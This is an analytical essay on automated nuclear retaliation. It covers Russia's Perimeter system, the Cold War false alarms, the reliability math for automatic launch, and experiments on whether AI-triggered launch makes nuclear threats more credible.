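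A state with submarines at sea and several people who can give the order might have a 99% chance that enough weapons survive an attack and a 97% chance that an order gets through. Its overall chance of being able to retaliate would be about 96%. A machine that fires after nuclear explosions on the state's territory could raise the chance of an order getting through to 100%, which would bring the overall chance to 99%, a gain of three percentage points.

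A state with a few missiles at known sites and one leader who trusts nobody else with the codes might have a 30% chance that enough weapons survive an attack and a 60% chance that an order gets through, so its chance of retaliating is 18%. The same machine raises this to only 30%, because it cannot launch missiles that the attack has already destroyed. To do better, the state must fire before the warheads land. A machine that launches on warning could push the figure close to 100% if its sensors work.

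States with small arsenals have the most to gain from automation, and they gain most from a system that launches on warning of an attack, which a false alarm can set off. These states tend to have few or no early-warning satellites, so they would be using the most dangerous design with the worst sensors.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general. The more confident nuclear states are that they can strike back, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

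North Korea fits the vulnerable profile best. It has a small arsenal, a single leader in command, and no known fleet of missile submarines on regular patrol. That may explain why its nuclear law provides for an "automatic" strike. The leader could instead give generals advance authority to launch, but a dictator who fears a coup may not want them to have that power. A machine would avoid giving it to them, although the people who maintain the machine could still join a plot.

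The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked centre that studies air power, describes short warning times as a particular problem in Europe, where Russian bases are closer (JAPCC 2024). Britain has a small arsenal and is within range of those bases, yet it relies on a submarine at sea carrying a letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the government is destroyed. This suggests that having a submarine at sea matters more than having many weapons or a long warning time.

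### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union had a large arsenal but feared decapitation intensely. From Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards its leaders believed that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, from the website of the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period called *The Dead Hand*. The Soviet state was also extremely hierarchical, and its leaders feared that everything beneath them would collapse if they died, as the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*. (Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, founded the Dossier Center, one of the outlets that investigated the system this year.)

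Soviet leaders also had less warning than American leaders. They could not count on detecting an attack with two different types of sensor, according to Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). They therefore had to assume that the first warheads might land before they had decided how to respond.

Lowther and McGiffin conclude from a similar shortage of time that the response must be faster, whereas the Soviet designers of Perimeter tried to make a slower response safe. Work on the system began in the 1970s, and it entered service in January 1985. The sequence below combines Hoffman's account with one from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces.

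1. Activation. When early-warning sensors report an attack, or earlier in a severe crisis, the supreme commander issues a "preliminary command". This connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them. Along with it, the commander can authorise command posts to retaliate on their own if certain conditions come about. It does not launch anything.
2. Explosions. Detectors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic signals and other effects. A radar warning alone is not enough.
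3. The link to the leadership. Equipment checks whether the command post can still communicate with the supreme commander. If it can, the officers wait for an ordinary order.
4. Transfer of authority. If the commander has given the authorisation, explosions have occurred and the link is dead, authority passes to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They can now order retaliation with their own codes.
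5. Command rockets. On the officers' order, rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads take off and fly over the missile fields. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos can then launch without their crews doing anything. Bombers and submarines can probably receive the signal too.

Writers use the name Perimeter in two ways, which causes a lot of confusion. Hoffman uses it for the whole sequence, while Podvig uses it only for the command rockets, which he describes as one of several backup channels. Podvig treats the conditions for a launch as part of the wider command system, so when he says that Perimeter is only a communication system, he isn't denying that officers in a bunker could start a nuclear strike.

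In effect the sequence is conditional predelegation. Eisenhower's commanders held their authority all the time and had to judge for themselves when to use it, whereas the Soviet duty officers had none until the leadership had switched the system on and instruments had registered an attack. This removes much of the danger that a subordinate will act too early. It also takes pressure off the leaders, who can issue the preliminary command on an uncertain warning and then wait, knowing that the country can still retaliate if they die. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet weapons official whose notes Podvig published, wrote that even the quickest planned retaliation required actual explosions first.

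Not everyone accepts this picture of Soviet patience. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1993 interview in which Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told an American interviewer that the real Soviet posture was to strike first, because the best-informed leaders did not believe their forces and command links could survive an attack. Podvig's book also emphasized early launch more than his later account from Khromov does. If Surikov was right, the motive for automating retaliation was even stronger than Khromov's notes suggest.

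### The version without officers

Soviet engineers did design a fully automatic trigger, and Surikov said that he and his staff were the ones who designed it. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute approved the concept, and so did Oleg Baklanov, the party official in charge of military industry. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was probably chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

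The book chapter describes a slightly different plan, in which the leadership would activate Perimeter in advance and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. This plan keeps a human on the loop, since doing nothing leads to a launch. The leaders could cancel after a false alarm, and retaliation would follow if they were dead. The planners rejected the plan because they might not be able to stop the process once it had started.

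The idea survived at least one of these rejections. In a 1985 memorandum, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, the leaders would switch the system on when war seemed imminent and tell the adversary. Announcing it made sense because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. It is therefore strange that the Soviet Union kept the real Perimeter system secret.

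Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, first described the system publicly, with Yarynich as his source. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision, and that the process became automatic only after the command rockets had launched. Hoffman came to the same view, saying in an interview quoted by Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets had drawn up plans to remove the men from the bunker but "backed off" because even they considered it too risky.

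These accounts agree on the main point but aren't fully independent, because the chapter in Podvig's book draws on both Blair and Yarynich. Surikov's interview and the Belyakov memorandum are better corroboration. The interviewer wrote up Surikov's answers from notes, but Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. The memorandum was written at the time by an official who wanted the automatic version and had failed to get it. However, Vitalii Kataev, another former party official, seems to have described the automatic trigger as a real part of the system.

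The reasons given in these sources concern risk, above all the risk that no one could stop the system. None of the sources reports a moral objection to letting a machine decide. Akhromeev's own reasons are unknown, but Lowther's claim that governments in Moscow lack scruples about automation does not explain why the Soviet military rejected a working concept that its own engineers and a senior party official supported.

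### The system today

Russia still has Perimeter. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern" it already was, The Moscow Times (2020) reported.

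In September 2026 three outlets published an investigation of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes purchases from 2018 to 2024 that included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. A Russian colonel wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

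Podvig agrees that Russia carried out a big upgrade but objects to the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. He published a chronology, from a poster by the military unit that runs the bunker, that dates the start of construction to 1982. He also sees no sign of panic in Moscow, since any nuclear power wants a command system that survives an attack. Lewis told reporters that the work reflects Russian concern about growing American capabilities, as Marina Esina (2026) wrote in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Both could be right, because the upgrade could be routine even if Russia is worried.

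More important for human control, Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky explains that a person makes the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode the sequence can run to the end once the leaders have switched it on and the conditions are met. Khalin helped develop Perimeter, so he is in a position to know. But he was writing partly for a newspaper for missile veterans, where boasting about the system would do no harm, and deterrence gives Russia a reason to let such claims circulate.

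Podvig replies that the automatic mode is not new, because the capability existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". His narrower use of the name may explain part of the difference, but he also seems to have changed his claim from the Soviet Union never built an automatic option to it never operated one. If so, the restraint was weaker than the older accounts suggest, because leaders can turn on an existing option much faster than they can build one. There is no public evidence that Russia runs the system in automatic mode in peacetime, and no way to know what its leaders would do in a crisis.

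### Restraint or near-automation

The Soviet Perimeter system can be seen as a case of restraint under strong temptation. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that launch authority is the last thing leaders would hand to a computer, and treats Perimeter as a possible counterexample. But the Soviet Union left that authority with people in a bunker, even though it feared decapitation, had little warning time, and had engineers with a design for automatic launch ready.

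The less flattering interpretation is that those people had very little left to do. Machines detected the explosions, checked the link, carried the order and fired the silo missiles, while the officers had a three-item checklist. Podvig asks whether it matters if an operator turns a key after seeing a red light or the signal turns the key directly. He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when people and computers assess a warning and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

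He is right that an officer who only follows a checklist adds little. But the divisions that ignored the mistaken order also had a procedure, and nearly all departed from it. Officers who know that nuclear weapons have exploded in their country, and who cannot reach Moscow, would have much less reason to doubt what they were seeing. They might still notice that the explosions were few or that a cable had failed, which a circuit would catch only if its designers had thought of it.

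With officers, Perimeter already allowed retaliation after the leaders' deaths and spared the leaders from deciding within minutes. Removing the officers would have protected only against their refusing to act or dying in the bunker. The Soviet Union's caution about machines was real, but it already had most of the benefit when it declined this last step of automation, so it gave up little ability to retaliate.

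## How often would an automatic system launch by mistake?

No state is publicly known to have left an automatic launch system running, so nobody can count how often one has gone wrong. The closest evidence is the record of the warning systems that would trigger such a system. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems several times indicated a nuclear attack that was not happening, and each time people judged the alarm to be false.

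### A test scenario and a cheap chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet strike, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The warning went automatically to other command posts, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained that a test scenario had got into the live display by accident.

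Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, as well as NORAD's processed version. They noticed in under a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

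According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display in a way nobody could later reproduce. Popular accounts instead blame someone for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but could not get the money. It got a test facility afterwards, for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

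Brown assured Carter that this fault could not recur, but seven months later a different one appeared. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see what it was sending, but SAC's display showed two incoming missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later.

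Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, according to the timeline in Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD assessed the data as false at 2:40, but nine minutes later an officer at the Pentagon still raised the alarm to a higher level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. When NORAD ran the same equipment again on 6 June to find the fault, the false twos reappeared in the data and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time.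 Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because the operators kept following their checklists even though they could see that the sensors showed no attack.

Hart and Goldwater thought the country had never been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. But Bowsher (1985), then head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They may both be right, since a bomber with its engines running is much closer to taking off than to attacking anyone.

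### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. A satellite indicated that one missile had been launched from an American base, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service that year, and ground radars showed nothing unusual (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today).

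Forden and colleagues' best guess is that sunlight had bounced off high clouds above a missile field in Montana. The satellite viewed the field at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the equinox, the sun and the clouds lined up with the satellite, and the clouds reflected sunlight at it.

The viewing angle was meant to prevent false alarms. The American filler messages were meant to check the lines, and the 1979 software test was part of developing a better warning computer. Each alarm probably began with something engineers had done to improve the system, which is a reason to doubt that more engineering will prevent every such failure.

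Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handed. Higher command centres would still have assessed the alarm, and if Khromov's account of Soviet procedure is right, retaliation required actual explosions. But a machine built to launch on warning would not have waited for them. Its programmers could have made it ignore attacks with only five missiles, as Petrov did, but five missiles might be enough for a decapitation strike.

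### How common the alarms were

Hart and Goldwater published official American figures on how often duty officers held emergency conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. There were 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, an average of nearly two a week. Another 3,703 conferences over the same 18 months dealt with routine matters, such as harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors.

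Four alarms went to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. The test scenario and the chip caused two of them. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon, and gave the warning "with high confidence", according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four real missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officials ended the conference after five minutes, when they established that the missiles would land in eastern Russia, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

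GAO counts the 6 June alarm as a fifth case, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, places it below that level. No alarm reached the final stage, which involves the president.

These figures are incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, though it thought they happened two or three times a year. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm might lead to war, but had to rely on American data from 1977 to 1983. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives between 43 and 255 emergency conferences a year for that period, and either none or two a year at the more serious level. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped".

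How often an automatic system would have fired by mistake depends on its trigger. A system that responded to every possibly threatening detection would have started a war within days. One that fired whenever an alarm was serious enough for a threat assessment conference would have done so four times in 18 months. One that waited for nuclear explosions, as the officers in the Soviet Perimeter system did, should not have fired at all. But it would have needed its own detectors, because warning displays could also be wrong about whether missiles had landed. According to Podvig, a display on 3 June falsely showed at one point that 220 already had.

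### The break-even sum

How reliable an automatic system would have to be depends on how much it deters attacks. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on the state, *r* the share of that risk that automation removes by deterring attackers, and *f* the yearly chance of a false launch. On average, automation prevents *a × r* attacks a year and causes *f* false launches. If an attack and a false launch are equally bad, automation does more good than harm only when *a × r* is greater than *f*.

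| | Secure state | Threatened state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of attack (*a*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share automation removes (*r*) | 10% | 50% |
| Limit on false launches per year (*a × r*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Failure-free years needed to prove it by testing | About 30,000 | About 600 |
| Errors allowed, with 78 ambiguous detections a year | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 15,600 |

The testing times assume that the state wants 95% confidence that the risk of a false launch is below its limit. A machine with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year has a 5% chance of running for about 30,000 years without a false launch. It would have a higher chance of passing a shorter test, so a shorter test wouldn't give the state 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of years needed is three divided by the annual risk limit.

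The 10% figure is generous for a state whose submarines already make retaliation almost certain. At 1%, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000 and the test takes 300,000 years.

This calculation ignores the risk that people will launch by mistake too. Strictly, *f* should be the extra risk compared with a human system. Lowther's complaint that critics hold AI to a standard they do not apply to people is partly justified here. The United States has run missile warning systems for about 65 years without a mistaken launch, but by the same rule of thumb this shows only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 22 a year, and nobody has shown that people meet the standard of 1 in 10,000 either.

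Testers could avoid a 30,000-year wait by running many copies at once, or by counting detections instead of years. If the machine faced 78 ambiguous detections a year, as American officers did in 1979, it would have to mistake no more than one in 780,000 for an attack. About 2.3 million simulated detections without an error would establish that, and computers can run that many.

But the result would hold only if the simulations resembled the conditions the machine would face in service. If an engineer had thought to simulate a chip writing twos into a filler message, they would have changed the message. Running a thousand copies does not help if they all miss the same problem.

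Requiring two independent sensors to agree would make mistaken launches much rarer, but perhaps not as rare as one would expect. Suppose that each sensor gives two ten-minute false alarms a year. By chance alone, the alarms would overlap about once in 6,600 years, which is still too often for the secure state. A third independent check would bring the rate well within the limit. In 1979 and 1980, however, the false data entered where computers combined or sent on the sensors' results, so more sensors alone would not have kept it out.

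### What the sum leaves out

The values of *a* and *r* are guesses. Nobody has attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, and that record is consistent with a yearly risk of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or much less. Raising *a* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes the limit ten times looser, so two governments with the same machine could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

The chance of a false launch also depends on political tensions. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia want evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but might accept one in a crisis. They quote Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence already points to war, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD also worried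 enough about sabotage that in a nuclear crisis it might have treated a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack.

A government could limit the danger by switching the system on only in a crisis. If it did so for 30 days every ten years, the secure state could tolerate one false launch per roughly 80 years of operation. But proving that the system met this standard would take about 250 years of testing in crisis conditions. In the main American example, the Cuban missile crisis, American forces spent only 30 days on heightened alert.

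An enemy would also try to cause errors. A hacker could look for an input that makes the machine fire, or one that makes it ignore a real attack. Hart and Goldwater were already worried about the second possibility, and asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data. Deception can also be physical. Barrett and colleagues include the case of a terrorist nuclear explosion that one power mistakes for an attack by the other, and a machine that waits for explosions before launching would be especially vulnerable to it. Years of testing without an opponent would reveal little about either danger.

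Two automatic systems might also set each other off. According to the National Security Archive, reporters asked an American defence official in 1980 whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might have started a chain reaction. He would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Would better AI change the answer?

AI could probably prevent many false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and detect unusual sensor behavior. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that scholars disagree about the overall effect. Some expect more accurate warnings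 that give leaders time to think, while others fear that machines will escalate before anyone can intervene.

Past false alarms suggest where AI would help. A simple program could have compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data and rejected the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980. After the chip failed, SAC told its duty officer to make that comparison by hand under most conditions. A program trained on years of cloud reflections could probably have dismissed Petrov's alarm too, but his satellites were new and nobody had that much data. GAO wrote of the October 1979 radar error that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Better software makes the exceptions rarer, which also makes their frequency harder to estimate.

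Agahi doubts that AI can judge whether a launch is a real threat, because that depends on political and military context that a system may lack. Her objection is less convincing as a permanent limit, since designers can give a program intelligence reports as well as radar data. She also worries about bad information, and cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. One strike is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the danger resembles that of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors worked but false data entered later in the process.

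A program may well become better than a duty officer at telling an attack from an error. That would lower *f*, and might eventually bring it below the limit. But a president could use the same program's warnings, so better accuracy alone would not be a reason to automate the launch.

### Few benefits, or too much risk

People who say that automatic launch is not worth it may mean that it would do little good (*a × r* is small), or that it would do some good but the risk of a false launch is greater (*f* is larger than *a × r*). Every false alarm in this record supports the second claim without showing that the benefit is small.

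A machine that never launched by mistake would lower the secure state's yearly chance of nuclear attack from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The argument from risk would no longer apply, but the argument from small benefits would, and the state would still lose little by forgoing the machine. In the threatened state, the same machine would halve the chance of attack, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, so a promise not to use it would mean giving up much more protection.

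The Soviet planners who rejected a fully automatic trigger are on record as fearing that they could not stop it. Better technology could address that risk. But submarines at sea and officers who can act after the leaders' deaths make an automatic system less necessary, however good its software becomes. A state without them, such as North Korea, would have more use for an automatic system but little warning data to test it with.

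## Could automatic launch make nuclear threats more believable?

A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea gains little from a machine that retaliates automatically, because its enemies already expect it to retaliate. A threat to use nuclear weapons first is much harder to believe, and having more submarines doesn't make it more believable. If Russia invaded a neighbour and threatened to fire a nuclear missile at anyone who intervened, NATO could reply that it would strike back, and that Russia's leaders knew this. NATO would be doubting Russia's willingness to fire. If a machine could remove that doubt, automatic launch would be useful even to the best-armed states, and they would give up an advantage by promising not to use it.

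### Why such threats sound like bluffs

Ellsberg (1968) writes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that most threats have "a certain built-in implausibility" because carrying them out also hurts whoever made them. When two nuclear powers can both retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat could be suicidal.

Self-defence is the main exception. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would defend France. President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

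A nuclear threat that supports a land grab is even harder to believe than one that protects an ally. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India let it keep the territory. Sceptics of nuclear coercion cite the episode as a failure. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined many such cases and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

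### Throwing out the steering wheel

As a graduate student, the American economist Thomas Schelling had an idea about bargaining that he later applied to nuclear threats. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The standard illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and nobody gains or loses if both swerve. If a driver thinks the other will keep going with probability *p*, he gets −*p* points on average by swerving and 1 − 101*p* by keeping going. He should swerve if *p* is more than 1 in 100.

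Even a small chance that one driver won't swerve is enough to make the other swerve, but a promise not to swerve doesn't create that chance. Both drivers know that, if neither has swerved yet, each would rather swerve and lose 1 point than crash and lose 100. A driver can make his threat believable by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash.

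Schelling thought that states did something similar. The about 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and if they had died in a Soviet attack, no American president could easily have stayed out of the war. The Soviet Union therefore had the last chance to avoid a war, and it never attacked.

A state can also raise the risk of disaster without making it certain. Schelling imagined two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance near the edge until the other gives in. This tactic, called brinkmanship, works because even a small chance of disaster can be enough to make an opponent back down.

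### What a machine adds

States had ways to limit their own choices long before AI. One was predelegation, which gives field commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted this during the 1964 presidential campaign, and Schelling thought part of the motive was "to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy". A Swiss order of 1940 required every soldier to treat any instruction to stop resisting an invasion as enemy propaganda. Some French writers proposed a law that would put their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

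Another method is to make the threat in public, so that backing down would embarrass the leader at home. Survey experiments in the United States suggest that this works only if the threat is clear. Respondents punished leaders who failed to carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not vague ones.

All these methods still leave the final step to a person. A general with advance authority may be too afraid to fire, and a president may accept the embarrassment of backing down to avoid nuclear war. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a machine would commit a leader more firmly. Once the leader has switched it on, it fires when its sensors detect the forbidden act, even if firing has become suicidal, and the rival's threats or offers can't change that.

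In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott reply that brinkmanship doesn't require anyone to give up the choice of whether to launch. People under stress get angry, feel humiliated and want revenge, so a rival can never be sure that a leader will act rationally. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy still had to choose how to respond, and nobody could be certain what he would do. If human unpredictability already makes nuclear threats fairly believable, automatic launch would do less to make them more so.

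American officials took Russia's threats over Ukraine seriously even though a human controlled the weapons. At one point, US intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. No state is known to have used automatic launch for coercion, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments to test how much it would add to a threat's credibility.

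### The Estonia experiments

They preregistered three experiments in Britain, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, Putin still led Russia, and Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend.

The participants first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and noted that Russian radar and satellites could detect either. He did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat that Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this red line. In one form of the explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically when early-warning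 sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking participants to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking, on a seven-point scale, whether participants would support Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it.

The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, and about half read each form of the explicit threat. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, apparently counting both forms together. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%, Schwartz and Horowitz reported in the preprint. Most of what Putin gained over a vague warning therefore came from making the threat explicit and did not require automation.

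People who read a threat of automatic launch put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the first group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the second.

The wording may have exaggerated the effect by stating outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. For the second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin, and recruited about 1,060 new participants. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

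The third experiment, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both forms of the explicit threat, in random order. The table shows the effect of automation in each experiment, compared with an explicit threat that Putin controlled.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
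| Willingness to cross the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Schelling's argument predicts that automatic launch makes the threat more believable and that the target therefore backs down. Both effects appeared only in the first experiment, which had the strongest wording. In the second, automation made the threat more believable but did not clearly make people back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, although they did not think nuclear use was any more likely.

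Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs might have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so chosen the safer course. Or they might have thought it easier to tell voters that they had backed down from an unprecedented machine than from another threat by Putin. The experiment tested neither explanation, but the second seems at least as likely because politicians have to defend their decisions in public.

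The result could also be a fluke. Nine points is only about ten of the 117 MPs, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. The other two measures showed no significant effect among MPs. A review of 162 paired studies, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that elites usually respond to experiments like these in the same way as the public, so the difference between the MPs and the public is another reason for caution.

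The MPs' estimates fit Pauly and McDermott's argument well. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when a machine would. They already took the human threat seriously, and automating it hardly changed their estimate.

### Proving that the machine is in charge

In both explicit versions, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare two strong threats, and they acknowledge that doubt about the system could weaken its effect. In a real crisis, this doubt would probably be the coercer's biggest problem.

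Unlike a burnt bridge or a garrison in Berlin, a computer's lack of an off switch isn't visible to an enemy. If Russia tested such a system by firing an unarmed missile, the test would show that the system could launch, but not that Putin was unable to stop it. Russia could show NATO the computer code, but NATO might then find a way to deceive or disable the system, and it still wouldn't know whether Russia was running the same code. After decades of research and interviews with people who built Russia's Perimeter system, experts still disagree about its automatic mode.

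In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West fought over Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Writing in the 1960s, Schelling granted that some people might find this intimidating. But he thought an American threat of automatic war would be hard to make believable, because the Soviets would expect Washington to think again and find a way to give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

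A coercer doesn't need to convince its rival completely, though. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 10% chance that Putin would launch if he had the choice, and a 95% chance that a working machine with no override would. If NATO believes there is a 30% chance that such a machine is on, its estimate of the risk is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 36%. The claim that the machine is on would more than triple the risk NATO perceives, even though NATO thinks the claim is probably false. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Schwartz and Horowitz think partial belief could be enough.

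That calculation favors the coercer, because it assumes that a failed bluff leaves the ordinary threat as strong as before. NATO might conclude that a leader who lies about a machine is also bluffing about the rest. The MPs' answers also suggest that they strongly doubted the automated threat. Taken literally, the automated scenario implied a chance of launch close to 100%, but their average estimate was 39%. They may have suspected an override, which the softer wording left open, or expected the machine to fail. Some may not have read the scenario closely.

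### The price of the threat

In Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment, automation did not provoke some of the backlash they expected. Compared with the human-controlled threat, the automated threat did not significantly increase how dangerous people thought Russia was, raise support for military spending, or reduce support for nuclear disarmament. Almost everyone may already have been so alarmed that automation could add little.

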